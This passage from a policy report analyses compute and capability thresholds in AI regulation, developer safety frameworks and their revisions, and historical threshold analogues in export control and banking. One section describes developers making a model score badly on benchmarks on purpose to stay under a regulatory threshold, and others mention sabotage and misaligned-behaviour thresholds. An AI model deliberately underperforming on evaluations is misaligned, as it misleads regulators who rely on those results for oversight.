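Heim and Koessler recognise a dilemma, since better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold but also a reason to raise it so that small developers are spared. Supporters of a lower threshold can reply that a model that helps someone make a weapon is just as dangerous if a small company trained it.

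Lowering the threshold would also increase the regulator's workload. At the end of 2024, Epoch AI's database contained at least five times as many models above 10^23 FLOP as above 10^25.

Some of the additional models covered by a lower threshold would be old ones that pose little danger. Better methods make new models more capable for the same compute, but they do not improve a model that already exists. Suppose a developer trained a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP in 2022. It was and still is weaker than the models the AI Act set out to cover, but a threshold of 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP would put it in the stricter tier.

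Legislators could avoid this by applying each lower threshold only to models trained after a set date. If the threshold halved every eight months, it would be 10^25 FLOP for a model from December 2023, 3.5 × 10^24 for one from December 2024 and 1.3 × 10^24 for one from December 2025. A model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP in December 2024 would be exempt, but one trained with the same amount of compute in December 2025 would be covered. The law would treat the two differently because the newer one is probably more capable.

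The date would need a careful definition, because a developer can train an old model further with new methods. Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider's later training counts as part of the same model, so a rule that used the date of the original run would exempt the improved version. Using the date of the latest substantial training would close this gap. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would also distinguish old models from new ones, by prohibiting new training above 10^24 FLOP but letting people continue to use existing models.

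A date rule does not help small developers who train new models. The law could give them lighter duties. For example, developers of models trained with compute between the lowered threshold and 10^25 FLOP could be asked only to notify the regulator and run a short set of tests for dangerous capabilities. They would face the full duties only if their models performed worryingly well. This fits Heim and Koessler's view of compute as an initial filter. An exemption based on revenue, like the one California uses for its heaviest duties, would spare small companies more completely. But it would also exempt small companies with dangerous models, which a falling threshold is partly meant to catch.

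### Adjusting for each developer's methods

A single lower number treats all developers as if they used equally good methods. An efficiency-adjusted threshold would instead keep the number constant and give more weight to compute that a developer uses efficiently:

adjusted compute = training compute × efficiency relative to a baseline year

Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, with compute converted to its equivalent using 2024 methods. A developer who uses 4 × 10^25 FLOP with methods three times as efficient has an adjusted total of 1.2 × 10^26 and must report the model. Another developer who uses the same compute with 2024 methods stays below the threshold. A uniform cut to 3.3 × 10^25 would cover both, although the second model is much weaker.

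California briefly considered a rule of this kind. A May 2024 draft of SB 1047, which was later vetoed, would have covered any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024" (quoted in Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*). The final version of the bill replaced this definition with fixed figures for compute and cost.

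Heim and Koessler call the adjusted quantity "effective compute" and advise against using it in regulation for now. Researchers disagree on which measure of performance to use and when to test the model. Prediction error is easy to measure but is a poor guide to practical effects, while benchmarks are closer to those effects but easier to manipulate. The regulator might also need access to trade secrets to check the result. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute more suitable for developers' own use, such as deciding when to pause training and run safety tests.

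The adjustment would also make the law less certain. If the first developer's methods were 2.4 times as efficient instead of three times, its adjusted total would be 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP and it would not have to report. The developer knows its own methods best and would have a reason to choose the lower estimate. Officials would also have to update the baseline tests as models became too capable for them.

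More complicated rules are harder to enforce. If crossing the threshold only means filing a report, a simple number that covers the most powerful models may be good enough. Precision matters more for a ban, because missing one model could defeat its purpose.

Supporters of a ban therefore propose slowing algorithmic progress as well as lowering the threshold. Scher and colleagues would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, and Barnett suggests that inspectors could track the relevant researchers and regularly interview them about their work. This would be far more intrusive than any existing compute threshold, and Barnett warns that it would become much less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves.

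A strict limit on training might slow algorithmic progress even without such controls. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. If that remains true, a ban on large training runs would also make it harder to discover the methods that would undermine the ban. A reporting duty like the EU's would not have this effect, because it leaves developers free to carry out those runs.

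## The case for measuring capability directly

A compute threshold works only as long as models trained with more compute can generally do more. Supporters of direct measurement argue that this link is weakening and that the legal duties attached to a model should depend on what it can do in tests. These supporters include the independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act's stricter duties. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they wrote that they had drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, and that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP might soon fail to single out the most advanced models. Among other things, they suggested exploring thresholds based on capability.

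### How capability comes apart from training compute

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results, such as correct answers to mathematics problems. Developers now use it after pre-training to teach models to reason step by step before they answer. The EU and California count computing operations from both stages equally toward a model's training total, although an operation used for reinforcement learning can add more or less capability than one used for pre-training.

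Models trained in this way also benefit more from inference, the computation a finished model performs each time someone uses it. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing compute threshold attaches duties to inference. In its example, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 FLOP in one that reasons for longer or makes many attempts. Under the Code of Practice, however, providers should consider inference compute when they assess risks, but only for models already in the stricter tier.

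*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests approximating a model's capability with a weighted sum of logarithms:

capability ≈ a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

If training and inference compute have equal weight in determining capability, a model with a hundredth of the training compute can catch up by using 100 times as much inference compute. If inference has half the weight of training, the model needs 10,000 times as much. However, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that a GPT-4-level model might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times its usual inference compute, though developers are quickly finding ways to use more.

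Counting inference toward a model's legal compute total would be difficult because users decide how long a model runs on each task, often long after its release. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* instead suggests adding a second, lower threshold. The law would cover every model above 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, and any model above 10^24 FLOP whose later training lets it benefit from large amounts of inference. Reasoning models are now common, so the lower threshold would probably apply to most new models near the frontier.

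Distillation, which means training a small "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher", creates a different gap. Suppose a teacher with 400 billion parameters took 10^26 FLOP to train and then generates a trillion tokens of synthetic training data. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, so generating all of them takes about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. If training the student takes another 10^24 FLOP, the student's total is about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a fifth of the EU's threshold, even though the student may inherit much of the teacher's ability.

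Some companies object to counting even the computation used to generate synthetic data. An industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, argues that developers cannot work out how much of that computation produced text they used for training.

*The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) concludes that training compute may quickly become a poor proxy for risk as distillation, fine-tuning and small specialised models improve. The project had support or input from Amazon and Microsoft, which have an interest in the outcome. But DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp outscored Grok-3 with less than a hundredth of the training compute, which supports the paper's conclusion.

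### Why a cheap filter may still be needed

Regulators cannot thoroughly test every model for dangerous abilities. Transformer's autumn 2024 essay *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* gives this as the main reason to keep compute as an initial filter, which Heim and Koessler also recommend. Start-ups below the threshold would avoid the cost of testing for abilities such as helping to make biological weapons.

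The essay appeared shortly after OpenAI's o1 showed how much a model could gain from reasoning for longer. It proposes that regulators also count the compute used for reinforcement learning or even inference, or cover any model that performs as well as those above the threshold, as a draft of SB 1047 did. These changes would help, because a dangerous model that falls below the threshold never gets tested.

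Cost is a strong argument against testing every model for specific dangers, but a weaker one against running quick general benchmarks. Suppose developers release 1,000 models a year and a thorough test costs $200,000. Testing them all would cost $200 million, while testing only the 30 trained with the most compute would cost $6 million. Running a $1,000 benchmark on every model would add $1 million, and regulators could then select the 30 most capable models for thorough testing instead of the 30 trained with the most compute.

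Regulators can get a compute figure before training begins, but benchmark results are not available until the model exists. By then, someone may have stolen it or the developer may be using it internally. A law could use both measures by requiring developers to give notice before very large training runs and to report benchmark results for smaller models once they are trained.

### A benchmark score in place of a FLOP count

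Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, describe how regulators could replace the FLOP count with a single score. The Joint Research Centre published their study in the same collection as the one by Erben and colleagues. The method has six steps:

1. Officials choose a basket of benchmarks that are widely accepted, public, cheap to run and varied. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest six, and use four of them in their example: MMLU-Pro (questions from many subjects), GPQA-diamond (very hard science questions), MATH level 5 (the hardest problems in a mathematics set) and HumanEval (short programming tasks).
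2. They collect the scores of many models, 33 in the example, and put the benchmarks on a common scale by subtracting each one's average and dividing by its spread.
3. They apply principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. In the example, this combination accounts for 69% of the variation between models. Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret it as general capability.
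4. They use the resulting weights to calculate one score for each model.
5. They choose a reference model that they consider just capable enough for the stricter tier. Its score becomes the threshold.
6. Every six months, they replace benchmarks that have become too easy and update the threshold and the testing instructions.

The formula in the example multiplies each benchmark result, written as a fraction, by a weight, adds the four products and subtracts 5.25. The reference model is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which Hobbhahn and colleagues chose only for illustration:

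| Benchmark | Weight | GPT-4o's result | Weight × result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.735 | 1.91 |
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 | 0.439 | 1.44 |
| MATH level 5 | 2.30 | 0.476 | 1.09 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.902 | 1.79 |

The products add up to 6.23, so GPT-4o scores about 0.98. The published score is 0.993, and the difference arises because the weights in the table are rounded. Once the benchmarks are on a common scale, each has 23% to 26% of the total weight, so a simple average would rank the models in almost the same order. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend that average for a regulator who wants the simplest reasonable method.

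Testing in stages would also spare weak models most of the tests. Testing could stop for a model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro, and the next stage would screen out models with low scores on GPQA-diamond and MATH level 5. Only the remaining models would need the more expensive tests, which involve longer programming tasks with software tools.

Using the score instead of training compute can reverse which models a threshold covers. Llama 3.1 405B took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train and scored 0.523. DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek used to build R1, took roughly a tenth as much compute and scored 1.827. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers the Llama model and misses DeepSeek-V3, while a threshold at GPT-4o's score covers DeepSeek-V3 and misses the Llama model.

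### How a newer reference model changes the law's scope

Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o as the reference for February 2025, but considered OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 more realistic by July. Their table includes o1-preview, an early version of o1, so it can show the effect of such a change:

| Model | Score | Reference: GPT-4o (0.993) | Reference: o1-preview (2.792) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 3.107 | In the tier | In the tier |
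| o1-preview | 2.792 | In the tier | In the tier |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.779 | In the tier | Out |
| GPT-4o | 0.993 | In the tier | Out |
| Mistral Large | 0.942 | Out | Out |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaves the stricter tier even though its score and abilities have not changed. The number of models in the tier, out of all 33, falls from nine to two. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that updates will remove models in this way. They find it counter-intuitive to lower the threshold, because the most advanced models keep improving.

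Their method therefore produces a relative threshold, which the Commission thinks the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities requires. A regulator who wanted an absolute threshold could calculate the same score but keep GPT-4o as the permanent reference. Measuring capability directly removes the need to estimate algorithmic efficiency, but officials still have to decide whether the threshold should rise as frontier models improve.

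Someone would also have to keep GPT-4o, the old reference model, available. Whenever officials replaced a benchmark, they would have to test the model on the new one to find out where the threshold lay.

### Saturated benchmarks and failed tests

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Hobbhahn and colleagues count a benchmark as saturated when the three most capable models are within one percentage point of the ceiling. Officials may lower that ceiling if some questions have wrong answers. By May 2025, Hobbhahn and colleagues thought HumanEval was plausibly saturated and expected MMLU-Pro to follow soon. They considered GPQA-diamond and MATH level 5 unsaturated in February 2025, but o3-mini had already reached 95% on MATH level 5. None of the four benchmarks is likely to separate today's leading models.

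A perfect model can score at most 4.90 on the formula, because the four weights add up to 10.15. Once several developers approach that limit, small errors determine which of their models ranks highest. This is a serious problem for a threshold that follows the frontier, but it matters less for an absolute threshold, because a saturated benchmark can still show that a model is better than GPT-4o.

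Errors also matter for models near the threshold. Suppose each benchmark result has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, the smallest error Hobbhahn and colleagues tested. The overall ranking would hardly change, but the error in a model's total score would have a standard deviation of about 0.13. A model with Mistral Large's true score of 0.942 would be measured above GPT-4o's 0.993 about one time in three.

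A badly designed test can produce a much larger error. DeepSeek-R1 scored −2.658, below a small Llama 2 model, because it repeatedly hit the output limit before answering. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe this as a known failure in a proof of concept. A regulator that made the same mistake would exempt R1 at the first step, because it scored 49.9% on MMLU-Pro.

Developers could also make a model perform badly on purpose. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect reputation to discourage this, since companies advertise their benchmark results. They would also give priority to the regulator's own results if these were substantially better than the developer's. But reputation is a weak deterrent near the threshold. Qwen2.5-72B scored 1.108 and could have dropped below GPT-4o by losing four percentage points on GPQA-diamond, a loss few customers would notice.

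The industry submission to the German lobby register calls capability evaluations the best metric, but concedes that benchmarks saturate and change too often to provide legal certainty. It therefore proposes a capability test as an optional alternative to the compute threshold, which it would raise to 10^26 FLOP. Providers given that choice would use the capability test mainly when it exempted them, so the option would narrow the law's coverage and still miss dangerous small models.

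General benchmarks also measure danger only indirectly. A model's score in mathematics and programming does not show whether it can help someone grow a pathogen. Tests for specific dangers are more direct, but their results can be hard to interpret. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials also gave ambiguous results, and took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials ended.

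### Capability thresholds that developers write

Because regulators have no agreed tests for most dangers, both the EU and California leave developers to define the capability levels that trigger stronger safeguards. In the EU, these levels apply to models already in the stricter tier. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the AI Act is relatively vague about how providers should assess and reduce systemic risks. The Code of Practice fills in the details. Measure 4.1 requires a provider to define "systemic risk tiers" for each risk, explain how it uses them to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and include a safety margin for errors in testing and later gains in capability. Measure 4.2 allows the provider to go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

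California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, as Mayer Brown (2025) explains. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the framework must describe how the company defines thresholds for judging whether a model can cause a catastrophic risk. An analysis by the California State Assembly confirms that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. The two sets of rules compare as follows:

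| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who defines the thresholds | The provider | The developer, if its revenue exceeds $500 million a year |
| Required form | Measurable tiers based on capability, including at least one that the model has not reached | No prescribed standard |
| Regular review | At least every 12 months | At least once a year |
| After a change | The provider records how and why in a changelog and sends the AI Office the full text within five business days | The developer publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change |

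Neither text requires a regulator to approve a new threshold before it takes effect. In California, a company that ignores its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. But a company that rewrites the framework first only has to publish the new version and its reasons. The Commission has more room to object, because the Code requires providers to justify their judgment that the risks are acceptable, and the Commission can enforce the underlying duties in the Act.

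OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, covers both sets of rules. For chemical and biological weapons, a model reaches the second of three tiers if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed date matters because equally capable models would appear to add less danger each year if OpenAI compared them with the latest public tools. The first tier uses publicly available information and search engines as its baseline, without a date.

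OpenAI's framework also shows how much freedom developers have. The Code lists harmful manipulation among four risks for which providers must define measurable tiers. OpenAI's public document contains no such tiers for manipulation and describes its approach as exploratory, though the version the AI Office receives may contain more detail.

### Comparison with models already accepted

The Code reduces some duties for a new model if the provider can show that the model is at least as safe as an older one (a "safe reference model"). The older model must either have completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result or have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025. The provider must also know enough about how the older model works and have no other reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable.

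The new model then has to meet three conditions. The provider must foresee no materially different way for the model to cause harm. The model's scores on benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities must all be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The provider must also know of no other difference that could materially increase the risk, though it may disregard minor capability gains that would not. The industry submission had asked for parity on only a majority of the relevant categories of general benchmarks, but the final Code kept the word "all".

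If a model qualifies, its provider does not have to give independent evaluators the free access that the Code otherwise requires after release. OpenAI also treats qualifying as a reason not to update its report on a model at the regular six-month check.

The comparison saves work when a company releases a slightly modified version of a well-tested model. But a chain of comparisons could permit baseline creep. Suppose each new model scores two points higher than its predecessor on a test of dangerous biological knowledge, and the provider dismisses each gain as minor. The fifth successor would score ten points higher than the original. The Code limits this risk by requiring newer reference models to have completed the full assessment, but the protection is weak if an assessment shortened by an earlier comparison counts as full. Comparing every successor with the original model would prevent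 this.

A reference model can also lose its status, for example after new evidence of danger. The provider then has six months to find another suitable reference or complete the parts of the assessment it had skipped.

### How companies have revised their thresholds

AI companies wrote capability thresholds before any law required them. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. These voluntary policies are partly separate from the documents companies use to comply with the law. Anthropic, for instance, has a different framework for laws such as SB 53. But the voluntary policies have a longer record of revisions, so they show how developers treat thresholds they control.

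Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a history of its changes. In October 2024 the company concluded that the ability to replicate autonomously did not automatically warrant stronger safeguards, and made it a trigger for further tests instead. In the same revision, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could speed up AI research. It also extended the maximum interval between full evaluations from three months to six, arguing that frequent deadlines had made the tests less thorough. Anthropic (2026) discloses that it had missed the latest three-month deadline by three days.

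In May 2025, the month it first activated its stronger "ASL-3" safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers they had to protect its models against. It excluded sophisticated insiders, though it had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders controlled by a state. The company argued that few employees could steal a model and that the biological threat came mainly from many users getting around its safeguards.

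The largest revision came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. That commitment had implied a pause if the safeguards fell short. The new policy turned the more demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic said it could not promise to follow alone. The company kept its existing protections and added regular public reports on its models' risks and a list of nonbinding safety goals.

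The revision also changed the threshold for AI research. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a written case that it had reduced the risks of misaligned behaviour. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold but that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, the company raised the threshold to a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic had meanwhile published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it did not simply avoid the analysis.

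In April, Anthropic said the new threshold referred to progress in AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity. If a model doubled productivity but a shortage of compute limited the acceleration in progress to 30%, the model would not cross the threshold. Anthropic described this as a clarification that did not significantly change the policy.

Anthropic said it made the February revision because its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slow to act, and one company might be unable to achieve some of the planned safeguards. Above all, it argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

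Many critics saw the change as a broken promise. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, think it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have been a credible warning that could have moved others to act, while a report admitting high risk will attract less attention. They also fear that other companies will weaken their commitments without becoming more transparent in return.

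On balance, however, Williams and Freund prefer an honest policy to a commitment the company would not keep. They relay Anthropic's argument that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because this would trigger costly safeguards or a pause. A legal threshold has the same problem if the developer both runs the tests and interprets the results.

Two of Anthropic's revisions came just as a threshold or its safeguards were about to matter in practice. That timing is consistent with avoiding inconvenient rules, but also with learning from experience, since a company learns most about a threshold when its models approach it. Not every revision loosened the policy. Anthropic added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes in March 2025 and one for sabotage by AI systems in February 2026.

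### When a competitor has weaker safeguards

Some policies allow a company to relax its safeguards because of what a competitor does. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company announced such a clause in April 2025. Anthropic had included narrower and then broader versions in its earlier policies, as Williams and Freund describe, before adopting a different approach in 2026:

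| Policy | Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe | Anthropic might loosen its restrictions |
| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival passes, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic might lower its own safeguards |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its requirements |
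| Anthropic, 2026 | All rivals with highly capable models can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk | Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay its models if necessary |

OpenAI attached conditions to its clause. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Its reasoning, which resembles Anthropic's, is that strict safeguards at one company prevent less harm if attackers can use a similar model elsewhere.

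Fortune (2025) reports criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. A basic objection is that the least careful company sets the baseline for the others. Once its release has raised the overall risk, a further increase from another company looks small. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the revision more generally, concluding that the new framework "isn't much of a commitment", partly because it includes little about how the company would test its models.

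The same revision removed persuasion from OpenAI's framework and left it to other company policies, such as restrictions on political campaigning. Three months later, the Code of Practice listed harmful manipulation as a risk that providers must assess, and OpenAI included that risk in the document it wrote for the Code. A law can therefore restore a risk category that a company has dropped, even if the company still sets its thresholds.

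Under earlier clauses in its policy, Anthropic started with demanding safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not follow. Its 2026 policy starts with more modest safeguards, which the company promises to strengthen if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The two approaches might lead to similar safeguards in practice, but Anthropic no longer has to announce an exception before it proceeds without the stronger protections.

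SB 53 requires a developer to follow its published framework, but the framework can contain an exception for competitors' conduct. Measure 4.2 of the Code has no such exception, and a provider must find the risks of its own model acceptable. However, Commitment 6 of the Code exempts a model from the cybersecurity measures if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief would gain little by stealing it. One company can therefore end this commitment for every weaker model by publishing a powerful one, even if the published model is dangerous.

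## Whether revisable limits tend to loosen

The EU has never changed its compute threshold, and the thresholds in California and South Korea have applied for less than a year. AI companies have revised their capability thresholds more often, but they wrote those thresholds themselves. Some older numeric limits in the United States have much longer records. Presidents repeatedly raised the limit on computer exports, and Congress raised the asset threshold for stricter bank supervision fivefold in one step. Regulators mostly tightened air-quality standards, and a formula now ties the threshold for reporting mergers to the size of the economy.

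### Export limits on high-performance computers

American companies need a licence to sell powerful computers to certain countries, because such machines can help to design nuclear weapons or break codes. In the 1990s the limit was expressed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. This is a measure of speed, unlike the FLOP totals in AI law. The President could revise the limit, and from 1996 it differed between groups of countries. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress, trace its history. The figures from 1996 onwards apply to a group that included China, Russia and India:

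| Date | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Multiple of the previous limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | – |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 |

Military buyers had a lower limit from 1996 until August 2000. No single increase after 1996 was much more than threefold, but together they raised the civilian limit 27-fold. Over the whole decade it rose almost a thousandfold.

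Officials usually justified raising the limits by saying that technology had advanced. The Federal Register's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) justifies the figure of 28,000 by citing the "widespread commercial availability" of computers up to that speed. The argument had merit. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so the 1996 limit would have required licences for many ordinary office machines. Buyers could also link cheap computers into a cluster. *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, found that clusters of uncontrolled machines had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, and called the export controls ineffective for that reason.

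Since 1997, Congress has required the President to justify each change to the limit in a report that covers whether other countries sell computers that fall between the old limit and the new one, all the military uses of such computers, and the effect of those uses on national security.

The 1996 rise came before this law. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the rise rested largely on a Stanford University study, which had concluded without empirical evidence that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already impossible to control. The study had not assessed what countries of concern could do with the machines, although the government had requested this. The Defense Department made no threat assessment either, because nobody had told it to. Computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. After the rise, exporters illegally sent 17 computers to a Russian nuclear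 weapons laboratory.

GAO found the justifications for both rises in 2000 inadequate, and its *Export Controls* (2001) reached the same conclusion about the rise to 85,000. GAO criticized the rise to 190,000 in the most detail. The White House had told Congress that ten named companies would be selling servers of about that speed by early 2002. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that auditors contacted all ten and found only one that made such servers. The prediction came from the computer industry, which had asked for the higher limit. Commerce Department officials said they had no resources to do their own study.

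The 2002 report also found little analysis of security. Defense officials told GAO that the figure of 190,000 MTOPS was based on the market and on what the government believed it could control. Yet in 2001 the Energy Department had concluded that computers of 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help Chinese weapons designers. The old limit also put little burden on exporters. In 2001 they applied for 16 licences for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS, and the Commerce Department approved 15.

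The Commerce Department replied that its review had been thorough. The State Department admitted gaps but said that clustering had made effective control impossible. GAO cited an October 2001 Defense Department analysis, which had found that a cluster could not match a single powerful machine. If the State Department was right, raising the limit gave up little security, because the limit no longer protected much. On the Defense Department's analysis, though, it gave countries of concern access to computing power they could not easily build themselves.

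The law's wording made it easy to overlook the total change, because each review starts from the latest limit and covers the computers between that limit and the new one. Other laws required yearly assessments of the cumulative effect of such exports, but GAO found that the Defense Department had not completed them. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), testimony given that May, also observed that the executive branch had not clearly stated which security interests the limit was supposed to protect.

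One country's revision can also lead others to change their limits. The United States coordinates these controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that agree on which sensitive goods to control. The United States raised its limit to 190,000 without the group's consent, while the other members stayed at 28,000. Within a year the group had adopted the American figure, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003).

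In 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with "weighted teraflops", a measure that gives more weight to specialised supercomputers, and set the limit at 0.75. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) bases this figure on tests and an assessment by the Defense and Energy departments, so the technical case was stronger than before. But GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the President's report again did not fully cover the three required subjects. The 2006 rule also mentions a related 500 MTOPS figure elsewhere in the regulations that officials had repeatedly forgotten to update.

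The new limit rose too. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the President reported one rise to Congress in 2011. The trade publication WorldECR (2017) describes another, from 12.5 to 16. In 2023 the limit went from 29 to 70, 93 times the 2006 figure. According to the bureau's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023), the new figure left room for a few years of growth. The bureau expected no change in the number of licence applications because the limit was "keeping pace" with technology.

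Much of this history is recalibration if the limit was meant to require licenses for only the most powerful machines on the market. If it was meant to keep militarily useful computing from certain countries, though, it became far looser, and by 2002 it was 19 times the speed that the Energy Department considered significant for Chinese weapons design.

### The asset threshold for stricter bank supervision

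After the financial crisis of 2008, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 directed the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to set stricter standards for banking groups with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion but let the Federal Reserve apply the standards to groups with $100 billion or more. In 2019 the Federal Reserve adopted lighter rules for many of these groups.

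Congress did not have to satisfy any test to make the change, and its main aim was to reduce the burden on mid-sized banks. Inflation was too low to explain the change. Consumer prices rose by about 15% between 2010 and 2018, and the American economy grew by about 37% in dollar terms. Adjusting the $50 billion threshold for either would have raised it to between $57 billion and $69 billion.

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups and their investors, had just over $50 billion in assets at the start of 2018 and more than $200 billion by 2021. It outgrew the old threshold but never reached the new one. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 customers tried to withdraw about $42 billion, and the bank expected requests for another $100 billion the next day. California's regulator closed the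 bank on 10 March. Its failure cost the federal deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion.

In its review of the failure, the Federal Reserve calculated which rules would have applied without the 2018 law and the regulations that followed:

| Rule | Without the changes | With the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Enough liquid assets for 30 days of stress | Full requirement; the bank would have had 91% of the required amount in December 2022 and 83% in February 2023 | No requirement yet |
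| Unrealised losses on bonds available for sale | Deducted from capital, for a main capital ratio of 10.4% at the end of 2022 | Not deducted, for a ratio of 12.1% |
| First stress test by the Federal Reserve | 2020 | 2024 |
| The bank's own regular stress tests | Required | Not required after 2018 |

These figures show that the bank faced weaker rules, but the old rules might not have saved it. To meet the full liquidity requirement in February 2023, it would have needed about $14 billion more in liquid assets, a tenth of the $142 billion that customers withdrew or were expected to withdraw. Its capital ratio would have been lower under the old rules, but still well above the required 7%. A stress test might also have missed the main danger. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* notes that the severe scenario for 2022 assumed falling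 interest rates, whereas rising rates caused the bank's losses.

Two rules in the comparison, the full liquidity requirement and the deduction of bond losses, would have applied because the bank had more than $10 billion in foreign exposure, not because of the $50 billion threshold. Regulators replaced the foreign exposure trigger in 2019. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that the bank might have kept its exposure below $10 billion if that trigger had stayed in place. On the other hand, stricter rules might have led the bank to raise capital or hold safer assets years earlier, which calculations from its actual accounts cannot capture.

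The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* lists mismanagement first among the causes, along with supervisors' slowness to see problems and act on them. It concludes that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient. It also says that supervision in those years was less assertive and put more emphasis on reducing burdens.

Others think even this blames the 2018 law too much. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* points instead to inflation and the Federal Reserve's own rate increases. The law firm Davis Polk contrasts the review with a later one by the Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General (OIG). The firm reads the later review as finding that the 2018 law weakened supervision only while the bank had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets. The OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank*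 (2023) does list the revised framework among several reasons supervision failed to keep up with the bank's growth, along with too few examiners and a lack of experience with large banks.

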